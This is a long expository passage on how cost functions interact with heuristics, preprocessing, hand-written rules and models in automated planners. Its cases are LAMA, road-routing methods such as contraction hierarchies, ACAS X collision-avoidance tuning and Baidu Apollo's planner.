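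Planners that read PDDL files usually compute the heuristic from scratch. A common method is *delete relaxation*, which ignores everything that an action makes false. When the delivery robot drives from the mail room to the courtyard, the relaxed problem treats it as being in both places. The problem becomes much easier because anything achieved stays achieved. The planner then uses the cost of a relaxed plan as its estimate. An optimal relaxed plan would give an admissible heuristic, but finding one is hard, so many planners use a quick approximation that can overestimate.

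If an engineer edits the goal or the costs in the file, such a planner recomputes its estimates, so none are out of date. This is the best case for the separate-input view. However, the new costs can still make the search work much better or worse. Richter and Westphal (2014) found this in *The LAMA Planner* when they analysed their own planner, which won the main category for fast, non-optimal planning at the 2008 International Planning Competition.

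LAMA combines a delete-relaxation heuristic with one based on *landmarks*, facts that must be true at some point in every plan. For a delivery, one landmark is that the parcel is on the robot. Both heuristics can take account of action costs, but a search guided only by cost can spend a long time on free actions. If the delivery robot has ten lamps that it can switch on and off at no cost, the search might try all 1,024 settings in the mail room before it tries one second of driving.

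LAMA therefore adds 1 to the cost of every action when it computes its estimates. Two actions that cost 1 each count as 4, while five free actions count as 5, so the heuristic favours the two actions although the five are cheaper by the stated objective. The size of this effect depends on the units. If an engineer converts all costs from seconds to milliseconds, the best plan stays the same, but the added 1 becomes negligible beside them and LAMA may search in a different order. In the competition's printer problems, where costs ranged from 2,000 to more than 200,000, adding 1 made very little difference.

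### What happened when planners ignored costs

The 2008 competition gave each planner 30 minutes for each of 270 problems. For each problem it solved, a planner scored the cost of the best known plan divided by the cost of its own plan. It scored nothing for unsolved problems. The organisers also ran a baseline, the older planner FF, with all action costs removed from its input. Richter and Westphal later recalculated the scores using better reference plans. LAMA scored 227, the baseline scored 169, and the other leading planners, which all used the costs, scored between 143 and 162.

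Richter and Westphal then ran versions of LAMA that differed only in their heuristics. Every version kept searching for lower-cost plans until its time ran out.

| What the heuristics estimated | Solved, without landmarks | Score, without landmarks | Solved, with landmarks | Score, with landmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of actions, ignoring costs | 254 | 220 | 254 | 229 |
| Cost | 224 | 194 | 249 | 217 |
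| Cost plus 1 per action | 223 | 201 | 252 | 227 |

The versions that ignored costs scored best on a measure that rewarded low-cost plans. Without landmarks, most of the difference came from problems that the versions using costs failed to solve. In a set of elevator problems, the version without landmarks solved all 30 when it ignored costs and 15 when it used them. Even on problems that all the versions solved, its first plans had lower costs on average when it ignored costs. Slow elevators cost less for each passenger considered alone, so the cost-based heuristic favoured complicated plans with many changes between elevators. The relaxation also estimated these plans poorly. When the researchers removed the limits on elevator capacity, the cost-based version solved 29.

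Ignoring costs did not always help. In one set of problems, the task was to break into a computer network, and costs represented the risk of exposure. Versions that ignored costs tended to choose plans such as entering other people's offices or emailing viruses. Those that used costs found safer plans, and in this set the relaxed plans guided the search well.

*Cost Based Satisficing Search Considered Harmful* (2011) gives a general reason for the trouble. If some actions cost far less than others, a satisficing search (one that accepts any good enough plan) guided by cost may examine very long sequences of low-cost actions before it tries a short plan that costs a little more. In the paper's experiments, searches guided by plan size did better. *Surrogate Search As a Way to Combat Harmful Effects* (2014) adds that most satisficing planners for problems with timed actions largely ignore the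 objective while searching, except to discard plans that can't beat the best one found so far.

These results fit the separate-input view in one respect. LAMA compared finished plans by the costs in the file, whatever its heuristics estimated, and an engineer could change those costs without touching the program. But the heuristic that works best depends on the costs, which is a form of entanglement. An engineer who installs new costs may need to decide again how much weight the search should give them.

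### Tables prepared in advance

Computing a heuristic during the search takes time, so some planners do the work beforehand. A *pattern database* stores the exact solutions to a simplified problem. For a sliding-tile puzzle, a program can ignore half the tiles, calculate the fewest moves needed to solve every arrangement of the others, and save the results. During the search, the planner looks up its estimate in these results.

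The saved numbers were computed for one goal and one set of move costs. If the cost of moving a tile rises, the table remains admissible but gives weaker guidance. It may overestimate if a move's cost falls, and it is not safe to use at all if the target arrangement changes. The same program can rebuild the table without any redesign, but rebuilding may take much longer than solving one puzzle.

### Road routing

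Route planners for cars show how much work such rebuilding can take and how engineers avoided most of it. *Dijkstra's algorithm*, which is A* with a heuristic of zero, finds the lowest-cost route on any map with non-negative costs. But it takes seconds on a map of Europe with 18 million junctions, which is too slow for an online service that needs answers in milliseconds.

*Contraction hierarchies*, introduced in 2008, are among the most widely adopted solutions, and Google Maps uses them, according to *Parallel Contraction Hierarchies Can Be Efficient and Scalable* (2024). A program ranks the junctions by importance and removes them one at a time, starting with the least important. When it removes a junction, it adds a *shortcut* between two neighbours if the best route between them went through that junction. To answer a query, it searches from the start and the destination at once, moving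 only towards more important junctions, until the two searches meet.

The shortcuts depend on the costs. If B is the least important place on the four-place map and A is the next, the program removes B first. It adds no shortcut from S to G at that point, because the route through B costs 7 and the route through A costs 5. When it removes A, it adds a shortcut from S to G with a cost of 5. If the cost of B–G later falls to 1 and the operators reuse the old shortcuts, a query from S never moves down to B. It returns 5 instead of 3, the same error that A* made with its old heuristic.

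Running the preparation again gives correct answers for the new costs, but it can take a long time. *Customizable Route Planning* (Delling, Goldberg and colleagues, 2011) measured this on the European map. The faster of two versions took 178 seconds to prepare for travel time and 1,257 seconds for distance. The method relies on routes between distant regions using the same major roads, and the shortest routes do this less than the fastest ones.

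Adding a penalty for U-turns, which looks like a minor change to a driver, had a larger effect. Delling and colleagues tested this on a compact map, which represents each junction once instead of once for each way of leaving it. Preparation took 846 seconds with a penalty of 1 second, but 23,775 seconds (more than six and a half hours) with a penalty of 100 seconds. Under the higher penalty, driving around the block can be the fastest way to turn back, so small streets become important. On a map that listed the exits separately, the time rose only from 3,407 to 5,799 seconds, and Delling and colleagues report that another team's tuning made the compact version more resilient. Still, the engineers had chosen the data structure and the ranking for ordinary travel times, and changing one penalty in the cost function could make them impractical.

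Their own method, *customisable route planning*, prepares the map in two stages. The first stage uses only the road layout to divide the map into cells, with as few roads as possible crossing between them. The second stage, *customisation*, takes a cost function, which routing researchers call a *metric*, and calculates the lowest-cost path across each cell between every pair of entry and exit points. A query then examines individual streets only near the start and the destination, and uses the stored costs for the cells between.

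In 2011 the layout stage took about an hour, or minutes in a slightly less thorough version. Customisation took about 5 seconds for either travel time or distance. In the version with four levels of cells, raising the U-turn penalty from 1 to 100 seconds increased customisation time from 5.8 to 7.5 seconds, and updating the data after a change to one road's cost took less than a millisecond. A later summary by the same team, *Customizable Route Planning in Road Networks (Extended Abstract)*, reports that customisation takes a second or less. Bing Maps (2012) announced that it had replaced the modified Dijkstra's algorithm it had used for years with this method.

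Other researchers divided contraction hierarchies in the same way. *Customizable Contraction Hierarchies* (2014), by Julian Dibbelt, Ben Strasser and Dorothea Wagner, ranks junctions by their position in the road network. If removing a few bridges would cut a map in two, the junctions at those bridges rank highly, because every route between the halves has to use them under any metric. The program also adds every shortcut that any metric might need and fills in the costs later. On the four-place map, it would add a shortcut from S to G when removing B, even though the route through A has a lower cost. When the cost of B–G falls to 1, customisation gives the shortcut a cost of 3, and the query returns the right answer.

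*Customizable Contraction Hierarchies* (Bläsius, Buchhold and colleagues, 2025) compares the methods on the European map. Its figures for ordinary contraction hierarchies and customisable route planning come from earlier measurements on a roughly comparable computer.

| Method | Preparation for the layout | Preparation for travel time / distance | Query for travel time / distance |
|---|---|---|---|
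| Dijkstra's algorithm | none | none | 2,359 / 1,973 ms |
| Contraction hierarchies | none | 109 / 726 s | 0.11 / 0.87 ms |
| Customisable route planning | 654 s | 1.05 / 1.04 s | 1.65 / 1.91 ms |
| Customisable contraction hierarchies | 367 s | 1.25 / 1.25 s | 0.14 / 0.18 ms |

All four methods return the lowest-cost route, so these planners pass the replacement test if their operators repeat the customisation, which is automatic and takes about a second. Separation initially slowed queries. Travel-time queries took fifteen times as long with customisable route planning as with ordinary contraction hierarchies, but the customisable version of contraction hierarchies removed most of that slowdown. This is good evidence for the middle view, that engineers can build separation in. Doing so took years, however, and *Optimized Customizable Route Planning in Large Road Networks with Batch Processing*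 (2026) still describes designing a structure that suits every metric as a challenge.

The methods also require an objective in which the cost of a route is the sum of the costs of its roads and turns. A driver who wants the best chance of arriving by nine o'clock has a different kind of objective, because the chance of being late on a whole trip isn't the sum of the chances on each road. Customisation as described here could not install that objective.

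### Rules that people write

People can often guide a search better than a general heuristic can, because they know what good plans look like. *The 3rd International Planning Competition* (2011), a report on the 2002 contest, describes TALplanner, a planner that uses *control rules*. These rules, an idea from the earlier planner TLPlan, discard branches that their author expects to be unproductive. With well-chosen rules, the planner needs almost no search.

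Another approach is to write *task networks*. The planner breaks a task into smaller tasks by following "methods" that a person wrote, instead of searching for any sequence of actions that reaches a goal, as *Provenance-Based Assessment of Plans in Context* (2020) explains. A method for delivering a parcel might be to load it, drive to the library and hand it over. In SHOP2, which won one of the top four awards in 2002, the person who writes the methods can also tell the planner which possibilities to explore first, according to *SHOP2* (2011).

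No program recomputes these rules when the objective changes. Suppose the delivery robot's engineers want parcels to arrive quickly and write a rule that the robot must leave the mail room as soon as it has one parcel. Later the university decides that saving battery power matters more. The best plan is now to wait and carry several parcels at once, but the rule discards every such plan. The robot will still leave with one parcel, whatever weight an engineer puts on battery use. Someone who read only the coded cost would expect the robot to wait, so the planner fails the audit test as well as the replacement test.

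Task networks have the same weakness, since the planner can only find plans that the methods allow. To install a new objective safely, someone has to remember why each rule is there and check whether the reason still applies. Not all such rules depend on the objective. "Never drive down the stairs" reflects what the robot can do, so it remains useful under any objective. But a planner treats both kinds of rule alike, and unless whoever wrote the rules labelled them, a later engineer may not know which ones depend on the objective.

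### Candidate generators

Many planners have one part that proposes a limited number of plans and another that scores them with the coded cost. The proposing part is a *candidate generator*. If $C$ is the set of plans that it proposes, the planner returns

$$\arg\min_{p \in C} \; \mathrm{cost}(p)$$

The cost function can rank only the plans it is given. For example, Wei and colleagues' simulated body compared 64 sampled movements at a time, and no choice of weights could have made it select a movement outside that sample.

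Suppose the delivery robot has a correct model, and its generator always proposes the three fastest routes to the library. The service road is the fourth fastest.

| Route | Travel (s) | Near people (s) | Cost with weight 4 | Cost with weight 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courtyard | 100 | 12 | 148 | 460 |
| Past the gym | 110 | 10 | 150 | 410 |
| Past the lake | 120 | 9 | 156 | 390 |
| Service road (not proposed) | 160 | 0 | 160 | 160 |

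With a weight of 4, the generator does no harm, because the courtyard is the best of all four routes. If the university then raises the weight to 30, the robot switches to the route past the lake, which costs 390 under the new objective, even though a route that costs 160 exists. An engineer might still conclude that the new objective is working, because the robot now spends less time near people.

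Retuning can't correct this. In the courtyard, a weight of 18 made up for the robot's model underestimating crowding, but here no weight will produce the service road, so the engineers have to change the generator. They could have it propose routes that are good by the current cost, but then they would have to update it whenever the cost changes. Or they could have it propose a wider variety of routes, but that takes more computing and may still miss the best one.

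Some planners widen the set automatically. Richter and Westphal explain that FF first considers only the actions its heuristic marks as helpful, then starts again with all actions if it exhausts these without reaching the goal. The restart keeps FF from missing a solution, but FF can still return a high-cost plan because it stops at the first one it finds. LAMA gives helpful actions priority without excluding the others, so it can also find plans that use other actions if it has enough time.

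### Whether heuristics affect only speed

Defenders of separateness can reply that a heuristic affects how quickly a planner finds a plan, not its objective, and this is right for an exact search that runs to completion. A* returns a lowest-cost route with any admissible heuristic. A planner whose heuristic overestimates can also find the best plan if it keeps searching until it has ruled out every plan with a lower cost. Similarly, the preparation done by the road planners in the comparison above changes how long a query takes, not the cost of the route it returns.

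The reply no longer holds when time is short, because the heuristic then determines which plans the search reaches before it must stop, in effect acting as a candidate generator. LAMA's results show that search speed affects plan quality. Richter and Westphal calculated that if its search had been 100 times slower, LAMA would have scored 183 instead of 227 with the same objective and heuristics.

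More time can reduce a heuristic's influence. In a set of manufacturing problems, only opening a new storage space had a cost, and the landmark heuristic did not distinguish high-cost plans from low-cost ones. LAMA's first plans scored 13.9 out of 30 with landmarks and 19.8 without them. When it used the full 30 minutes to look for better plans, the scores were 27.4 and 28.3. Most of the difference came from stopping early, as one would expect from the reply.

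The reply also fails for rules that discard plans permanently, since more time doesn't bring those plans back. It fails for greedy search too, which follows the heuristic and accepts the first plan it completes. *Greedy best-first search* goes to the place with the lowest $h$ and ignores $g$. On the original four-place map, it would go to A because 4 is less than 5, even if the road from S to A cost 100. Some schedulers for planetary rovers are greedy in another way, placing activities one at a time in order of priority.

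Operators can sometimes check how much worse a route might be because of the heuristic. If the heuristic is admissible, the lowest $f$ among the waiting places is a lower limit on the cost of any route not yet found. A planner that has to stop early can report this limit alongside its best route. If the limit is close to that route's cost, a better heuristic could not have improved the result by much. But the limit is valid only if the heuristic is admissible for the current costs. In the example where the cost of B–G falls to 1, A* stops with a route that costs 5 while B is waiting with an $f$ of 7. A planner still using its old heuristic would therefore wrongly report that no cheaper route existed.

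## How the costs of an aircraft collision avoidance system were set

ACAS X, the successor to the TCAS collision warning system, is less affected by limited search than most planners, because a computer calculates the cost of every action in every state before takeoff. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began formal research on it in 2009, and engineers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory developed its logic. They have published its costs, their reasons for many of them, and the results of changing them, so ACAS X is an unusually good case for checking whether the numbers in a deployed planner's cost function describe what anyone wants.

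The main version of ACAS X, ACAS Xa, is for airliners. Others are for drones, helicopters and special procedures such as approaches to parallel runways.

### From a cost function to a table

Once a second, ACAS X decides whether to show the pilots an instruction, called a *resolution advisory*. The advisory can be to climb or descend, or something milder such as "do not climb". Asmar and Kochenderfer (2013), in *Optimized Airborne Collision Avoidance in Mixed Equipage Environments*, describe an encounter with five variables: the difference in altitude between the two aircraft, the vertical speed of each, the time until they might collide, and the advisory on display, including how soon the pilots will act on it. Rounding each variable to a grid gives about 15 million states.

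The system is meant to avoid a *near mid-air collision*, in which two aircraft pass within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Dynamic programming works backwards from that moment to find the lowest expected cost of each action in every state.

In a simplified example with invented probabilities, two aircraft are at the same altitude, and the planner can issue an alert 20 or 10 seconds before they pass. A near collision costs 1 and an alert costs 0.01. If the aircraft are still level at 10 seconds, the chance of a near collision is 40% without an alert and 5% with one. The alert's expected cost is 0.01 + 0.05 = 0.06, against 0.40 for doing nothing, so the planner would alert. An alert at 20 seconds leaves a 1% chance of a near collision, so its expected cost is 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02. If the planner waits, there is a 50% chance that the aircraft will drift apart and need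 no alert, so the expected cost of waiting is 0.5 × 0.06 = 0.03. The planner therefore alerts at 20 seconds.

Now suppose the model gives the aircraft a 70% chance of drifting apart. Waiting costs 0.3 × 0.06 = 0.018, and the planner waits. An engineer could reverse the effect of this change to the model, making the planner alert at 20 seconds again, by lowering the cost of an alert below about 0.007.

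The real table stores the costs of actions instead of the best actions because the aircraft is usually between grid points and its sensors are imperfect. The system therefore has to average over several possible states, which it can do with numerical costs but not with actions such as "climb" and "descend". On board, it gives each possible state a weight, averages the stored costs over those states, and picks the action with the lowest resulting cost. *Robust Airborne Collision Avoidance through Dynamic Programming* (Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2011) describes a simulated encounter in which these costs were 0.012 for descending, 0.013 for no advisory and 0.020 for climbing. The planner chose to descend, and the aircraft passed 396 feet apart vertically, compared with 94 feet with TCAS.

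This method assumes the aircraft's exact state will be known one second later. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos note that this shortcut works well on many problems but tends to fail when some actions greatly reduce the uncertainty. ACAS X therefore uses approximations in its planning as well as in its model.

### What the published costs imply

Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos published an early set of costs in 2011, and Asmar and Kochenderfer published a later set that engineers had tuned several times.

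| Event | Cost in 2011 | Cost in 2013 | Events equal to one near collision, 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near mid-air collision | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Alert | 0.01 | 0.0025 | 400 |
| Reversal (climb to descend, or the opposite) | 0.01 | 0.008 | 125 |
| Strengthening (a faster climb or descent) | 0.009 | 0.009 | 111 |
| Each second with no advisory | −0.0001 | −0.000000001 | – |

*Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X) Overview* (Castle, 2014), an FAA briefing from June 2014, still listed the 2011 values, written as rewards, perhaps just to illustrate the method.

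If we consider only these costs, an alert was worthwhile in 2011 when it reduced the chance of a near collision by more than one percentage point, while in 2013 a quarter of a point was enough. But the 2013 function also has separate costs for particular kinds of alert, so the lower threshold does not show that the designers had become four times as willing to bother pilots for the sake of safety. For example, telling pilots to change their vertical speed when the aircraft are more than 500 feet apart in altitude adds 0.01 to the cost. The total for such an alert is at least 0.0125, which is more than any alert cost in 2011.

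The last row is a small reward that encourages the system to end an advisory once the danger has passed. In 2011, 100 seconds without an advisory offset the cost of one alert. In 2013, it would have taken 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. Since the table covers only the last 40 seconds before a possible collision, the newer reward can do little more than break ties. Probably nobody decided that time without an advisory had become 100,000 times less valuable.

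The 2011 report describes its costs as chosen "somewhat arbitrarily", apart from keeping the cost of an alert low relative to that of a collision and the cost of a strengthening below that of a reversal. It also gives a more systematic way to set the alert cost. Engineers compute a table for each of many alert costs, simulate every table, and plot safety against the frequency of alerts. They can then choose the cost that gives the fewest alerts at a required level of safety, or the greatest safety for a tolerable number of alerts.

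With this method, people choose the level of safety and simulations determine the alert cost. The same safety requirement would give a different alert cost if pilots responded faster or the airspace became busier, so the 400 to 1 ratio does not necessarily match anyone's opinion of how bad an unnecessary alert is.

### Nine rounds of tuning

*Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System for Safe, Suitable, and Acceptable* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) describes how the team revised the costs nine times in fifteen months to prepare for a flight test. In each round, a computer produced a new table and the team simulated it on two main sets of encounters. To measure safety, the team used millions of encounters generated by a statistical model based on nine months of US radar data. The team used recordings of more than 100,000 real encounters around busy airports, all of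 which had triggered TCAS, to estimate how often the new system would disturb normal flights.

The team judged the results by safety, disruption to air traffic, and whether pilots would accept the advisories. ACAS X had to do at least as well as TCAS on every measure. After each round, the team listed and ranked the areas that fell short, worked out which costs affected them, and changed those costs. If the existing terms could not produce the desired behaviour, the team added new ones.

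In the first three rounds, ACAS X issued fewer alerts than TCAS overall but more instructions to climb or descend, which disrupt flights the most. The team raised the general cost of an alert and added a penalty based on the difference between the advised and current vertical speeds. Over the next six rounds, milder advisories, such as instructions to level off, replaced many of the climbs and descents.

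Reversals were a bigger problem. The first version issued nearly five times as many as TCAS. In one encounter it reversed ten times in 21 seconds and still failed to resolve the conflict. At the 2011 cost, ten reversals add up to only 0.1, so a planner would accept all ten if it predicted they would cut the chance of a near collision by more than ten percentage points. The team raised the cost of a reversal and made the cost of any further reversal in the same encounter infinite.

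The final version of ACAS X was much safer than TCAS. The standard measure is the *risk ratio*, the probability of a near collision with the system divided by the probability without it. It was 59% lower for ACAS X (1.48%) than for TCAS (3.60%). The ratio includes near collisions that the system causes, which fell from 1.62% to 0.81%. Altitude crossings, in which an aircraft climbs or descends through the other's altitude, fell by 53%. However, strengthenings rose by 6%, because ACAS X tends to start with the mildest advisory that seems safe and strengthen it later if necessary.

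The paper gives two figures for the reduction in alerts. The abstract and the table of results put it at 59%, but the main text says 50%. The table also gives reductions of 62% for major airlines, 64% for regional airlines and 52% for business jets. No weighted average of these can be as low as 50%, so 59% is more likely to be right if those groups cover all the flights. (The figures for reversals also differ, at 65% in the table and 68% in the text.)

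Castle's briefing reports a smaller improvement. Run 9, apparently the version prepared for the flight test, issued alerts in 98,546 encounters, 30% fewer than the 140,265 for TCAS. Those encounters included military flights, formation flights and approaches to parallel runways, which may account for much of the difference. Run 11, apparently the first tuned to allow for biased altimeters, reduced alerts by 15%. Run 12, with the same kind of surveillance as TCAS, reduced them by 33%.

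By then, a program did part of the tuning. It tried different parameter values, taking about five minutes to compute a table for each and about twenty to simulate it. It used the results to build a *surrogate model*, a fast approximation that predicts how well untried settings would perform, and used this model to choose what to try next. About once a week, analysts reviewed the best candidates and updated the program's goals to reflect their preferences.

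The parameters that Castle lists include the costs of reversals, strengthenings and changes in vertical speed, as well as "modeled acceleration noise", which sets how erratically aircraft fly in the planner's model. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos had suggested estimating this number from radar data. Once a program adjusts the number to improve the final score, it may no longer be the best estimate of how aircraft actually fly.

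### Costs added in flight

The table can't include everything that matters. Its costs depend only on the current state and action, so a charge that depends on what happened eight seconds ago would need another state variable. A new variable with ten possible values would make the table ten times as large. The engineers therefore added *online costs*, which the system computes during the flight and adds to the costs from the table. Asmar and Kochenderfer list these among others:

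| Situation | Online cost |
|---|---|
| Any advisory below about 1,000 feet | infinite |
| An instruction to descend faster, below about 1,550 feet | infinite |
| Any advisory in the first 3 seconds of tracking an aircraft | infinite |
| Reversing within 10 seconds of the last advisory | 0.05 |
| Changing to another advisory, other than a reversal, within 10 seconds | 0.025 |
| Issuing an advisory within 10 seconds of ending one | 0.05 |

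Each altitude limit has two values, so that advisories don't flicker on and off near the boundary. A descending aircraft stops receiving advisories at 900 feet, and a climbing one starts receiving them at 1,100 feet. The three-second delay compensates for a weakness in the sensing by giving the tracking software time to settle, and a better tracker might not need it.

The two sets of costs have to be added together to compare reversals with strengthenings. In the 2013 table, a reversal has a lower cost than a strengthening, the opposite of 2011, although reversals were one of the team's main concerns. But with the online costs added, the totals in the first ten seconds after an advisory are 0.058 for a reversal and 0.034 for a strengthening, so the reversal again has the higher cost.

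The table is computed without the online costs. It may therefore favour an early climb because a later reversal is counted as costing 0.008, when in flight that reversal would cost more than seven times as much. Asmar and Kochenderfer acknowledge a similar mismatch in the rules for coordinating two aircraft. The table is built as if the other aircraft had no collision avoidance system and coordination never restricted later advisories. They say the stored costs may therefore be inaccurate, but do not expect this to impair performance significantly.

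When both aircraft have such a system, they exchange messages so that they don't both climb. If they choose the same direction at the same moment, the one with the lower identification number has priority and the other must reverse. In one simulated encounter, the aircraft without priority began to manoeuvre as instructed. The priority aircraft's model did not account for this, and its tracker was slow to detect it, so the system reversed its own advisory twice. The aircraft passed 35 feet apart. The engineers added an online cost that prevents the priority aircraft from reversing for 10 seconds after a conflicting message if the two are within 200 feet vertically. With this cost, they passed 385 feet apart.

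In 500,000 simulated encounters between two equipped aircraft, ACAS X with the basic coordination rule had a risk ratio of 1.07%, worse than the 0.88% for TCAS. With all the online costs, its risk ratio fell to 0.33%.

Whether the ban on reversals makes passengers safer also depends on how often crews ignore advisories, even though everyone's aim is the same. When both crews followed their advisories, the ban reduced the risk ratio from 0.59% to 0.33%. When the crew without priority ignored theirs, the ban raised the ratio from 2.49% to 2.89%, because the other aircraft had to wait before it could reverse. TCAS had a ratio of 5.14% in that case.

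### Tests with a wrong model

The developers knew that the real airspace would differ from their model. In *Robustness of optimized collision avoidance logic to modeling errors*, Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and Radecki (2010) warned that inaccuracies in the model could make the deployed system vulnerable, and studied how well the optimised logic performed despite them. The 2011 report by Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos gives detailed results on the same question.

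In one experiment, they computed a table assuming that aircraft accelerate vertically at random with a typical size of 8 feet per second squared. They then simulated flights with values from 0 to 15. The optimised logic significantly outperformed TCAS throughout this range. It issued the fewest alerts when the simulated value was 8, the value assumed in the table.

They also kept the simulated flights at 8 and varied the value in the model. When that value represented more erratic flight, the planner issued more alerts and there were fewer near collisions. Reducing the cost of an alert has the same two effects, so engineers can adjust either number to trade off alerts against safety.

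A harder test used the encounter model based on radar data, in which aircraft turn and change speed in ways that the planner's model leaves out. The researchers also tried *robust dynamic programming*, which assumes the worst of several models at each step. The models they used had accelerations of 4, 6 and 8.

| Logic | Cost of an alert | Encounters with a near collision | Encounters with an alert |
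|---|---|---|---|
| TCAS | – | 1.13% | 92.9% |
| Optimised for one model | 0.01 | 0.09% | 93.2% |
| Optimised for the worst of three models | 0.01 | 0.03% | 96.3% |
| Optimised for the worst of three models | 0.10 | 0.29% | 83.1% |

These percentages are high because the encounters were set up to be dangerous. The second row supports the view that the objective can be separate from the model. The model was wrong in both its structure and its parameters, and nobody retuned the costs to compensate, yet near collisions were still about thirteen times rarer than with TCAS.

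But TCAS is a weak comparison for measuring how much the costs depended on the model. The researchers would have had to compare the planner with one retuned for the new conditions. The second and third rows do show some dependence. The cost of an alert is 0.01 in both, yet the planner issues more alerts when it guards against several models. Engineers who wanted the original number of alerts would have to raise that cost.

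### Which costs describe what people want

Some terms in the cost function clearly describe things people care about. A near collision is bad under any model, and so is an unnecessary instruction to climb. The penalty for changing vertical speed is another such term, even though engineers added it during tuning. In the first three rounds, the planner limited the number of alerts, as its cost function specified. The team then realised that they also cared how disruptive each alert was. This tuning therefore improved the description of the objective rather than compensating for a fault elsewhere.

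The cost of a reversal partly reflects a preference and partly a prediction about pilots' behavior. Pilots dislike reversals, but Holland and colleagues also explain that a reversal may confuse them or make them reluctant to carry it out. This second reason concerns how pilots behave, so it could go in the model as a lower chance that they comply. If engineers did that and left the cost unchanged, the planner would count the same problem twice.

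The engineers used other terms in the cost function to write rules. The 2013 function assigns a cost of 1, the same as for a near collision, to certain prohibited changes of advisory and to an instruction to maintain a climb or descent slower than 1,500 feet per minute. These costs would be absurd as statements of value, since nobody thinks that such an instruction is as bad as nearly hitting another aircraft.

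The function also gives a credit of 0.0001 for "do not climb", much larger than the credit for no advisory. If the planner collects it every second, as it does the credit for no advisory, 25 seconds of "do not climb" would cancel the cost of issuing the alert. Taken literally, this means the designers would rather have the advisory stay on the display than disappear. Asmar and Kochenderfer explain that the credit is meant to encourage less aggressive advisories.

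The designers can reasonably reply that tuning is how the objective gets specified. Nobody can tell by introspection how many unnecessary alerts are as bad as one near collision, but anyone can see that ten reversals in 21 seconds are unacceptable. If computers are to optimise the logic for agreed metrics, as Kochenderfer and colleagues proposed in 2010, then designers should adjust the costs until the logic performs acceptably on those metrics. Tuning is also faster than the old method. Holland and colleagues report that the latest revision of TCAS had taken nearly six years to develop and validate, although it contained few changes.

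This account convincingly places the objective in the metrics, the ranking of their importance, and the experts' judgements of individual encounters. People can discuss these without knowing how the planner works, as they can with the performance weights in the pendulum experiments. But the coded costs are whatever numbers score well with a particular model, tracker and set of online costs. If engineers replaced one of those parts, they could keep the same metrics but would need to check the costs again.

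### Approval and the Potomac collision

Regulators now allow airlines to use ACAS Xa but do not generally require it. The International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets worldwide standards, has accepted it as an alternative to the current version of TCAS. *Implementation of the regulatory needs in support of the SESAR deployment* (2024), an opinion from the European Union's aviation safety agency (EASA), proposed allowing voluntary use of ACAS Xa in European airspace. FlightGlobal reported that the resulting law would take effect on 10 March 2025. Aircraft that can carry more than 19 passengers or weigh more than 5.7 tonnes at take-off must have one of the two systems. FlightGlobal also reported that US regulators have acted to permit ACAS X in commercial airspace.

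A collision in January 2025 drew attention to one of the online costs. An airliner and a US Army helicopter collided over the Potomac River near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people on board. The final report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), listed gaps in both aircraft's collision avoidance technology among the safety issues. The airliner's TCAS worked as designed, but NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* explains that altitude limits prevented it from issuing a resolution advisory.

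ACAS Xa has similar limits. Neal Suchy, who manages the FAA's TCAS programme, testified at an NTSB hearing in July 2025 that either system would have given only a traffic alert, which warns pilots about another aircraft without telling them what to do. To get a resolution advisory, he said, "you'd have to lower the inhibits". FlightGlobal also reported that a prototype of the helicopter version, ACAS Xr, would have alerted the helicopter's crew 73 seconds before the collision.

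In the 2013 design, these inhibits are the infinite costs in the first two rows of the table of online costs. They mean that the system issues no advisory below the limit, even if a collision is certain. The infinite costs make more sense as a substitute for height above the ground, which is not one of the model's five state variables, than as a statement of what people want, which would be indefensible. In 2011, Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos had suggested adding height to the table and heavily penalising instructions to descend at low altitude. This would let the planner weigh the danger of the ground against the danger of the other aircraft, but would make the table much larger.

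An engineer could lower the limits by changing a few numbers, but deciding whether that would make flights safer requires evidence about how crews respond to advisories just before landing and how often normal traffic near airports would trigger them. The NTSB has pressed for changes to the limits, and the Air Line Pilots Association's *Preventing the Next Tragedy* (2026) reports that the board also recommended moving both new and existing aircraft to ACAS X. The ALERT Act, a bill in Congress, would require the FAA to evaluate whether lowering the limits in ACAS Xa is feasible, but in the NTSB's view this does not fully implement its recommendations. *NTSB Presses Congress to Enact All 50 DCA Collision Safety Fixes* (De Vries, 2026) reported in late July that lawmakers had left for their summer recess without agreeing on a final aviation safety bill.

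## How costs are set in planners for cars and robots

ACAS X can store the cost of every action because an encounter between two aircraft takes only five variables to describe. A car in a city may have dozens of road users around it, so its planner has to search while the car is driving and has about a tenth of a second for each plan. Its engineers need cost weights that work with a limited search as well as an imperfect model.

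### The cost terms in Baidu's Apollo

The Chinese company Baidu publishes the code of its driving platform, Apollo, so outsiders can read the costs its planner uses. *Baidu Apollo EM Motion Planner* (Fan, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) describes a planner that had run on dozens of cars since September 2017 and had driven about 68,000 kilometres by May 2018.

For each lane it might use, the planner chooses a path and then a speed along that path. To find a path, it lays a grid of points over the road ahead, joins them with smooth curves and searches for the sequence with the lowest cost. If $y(s)$ is the car's sideways position after $s$ metres of road, and $g(s)$ is the centre of the lane, the cost is

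$$\int \Big[\, w_1\, y'(s)^2 + w_2\, y''(s)^2 + w_3\, y'''(s)^2 + \big(y(s)-g(s)\big)^2 \Big]\,ds \;+\; C_{\text{obs}}$$

The first three terms penalise pointing away from the lane's direction, curving, and changing curvature abruptly. The obstacle cost $C_{\text{obs}}$ is zero when obstacles are far away, rises as the car gets closer, and jumps to a large constant inside a safety buffer. The speed step adds up similar penalties for departing from a reference speed, acceleration, jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes), and closeness to obstacles.

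Most of these terms describe things that passengers and other road users care about, as expected if the objective were a separate input. Traffic laws are hard constraints outside the sum, so no weight can override them.

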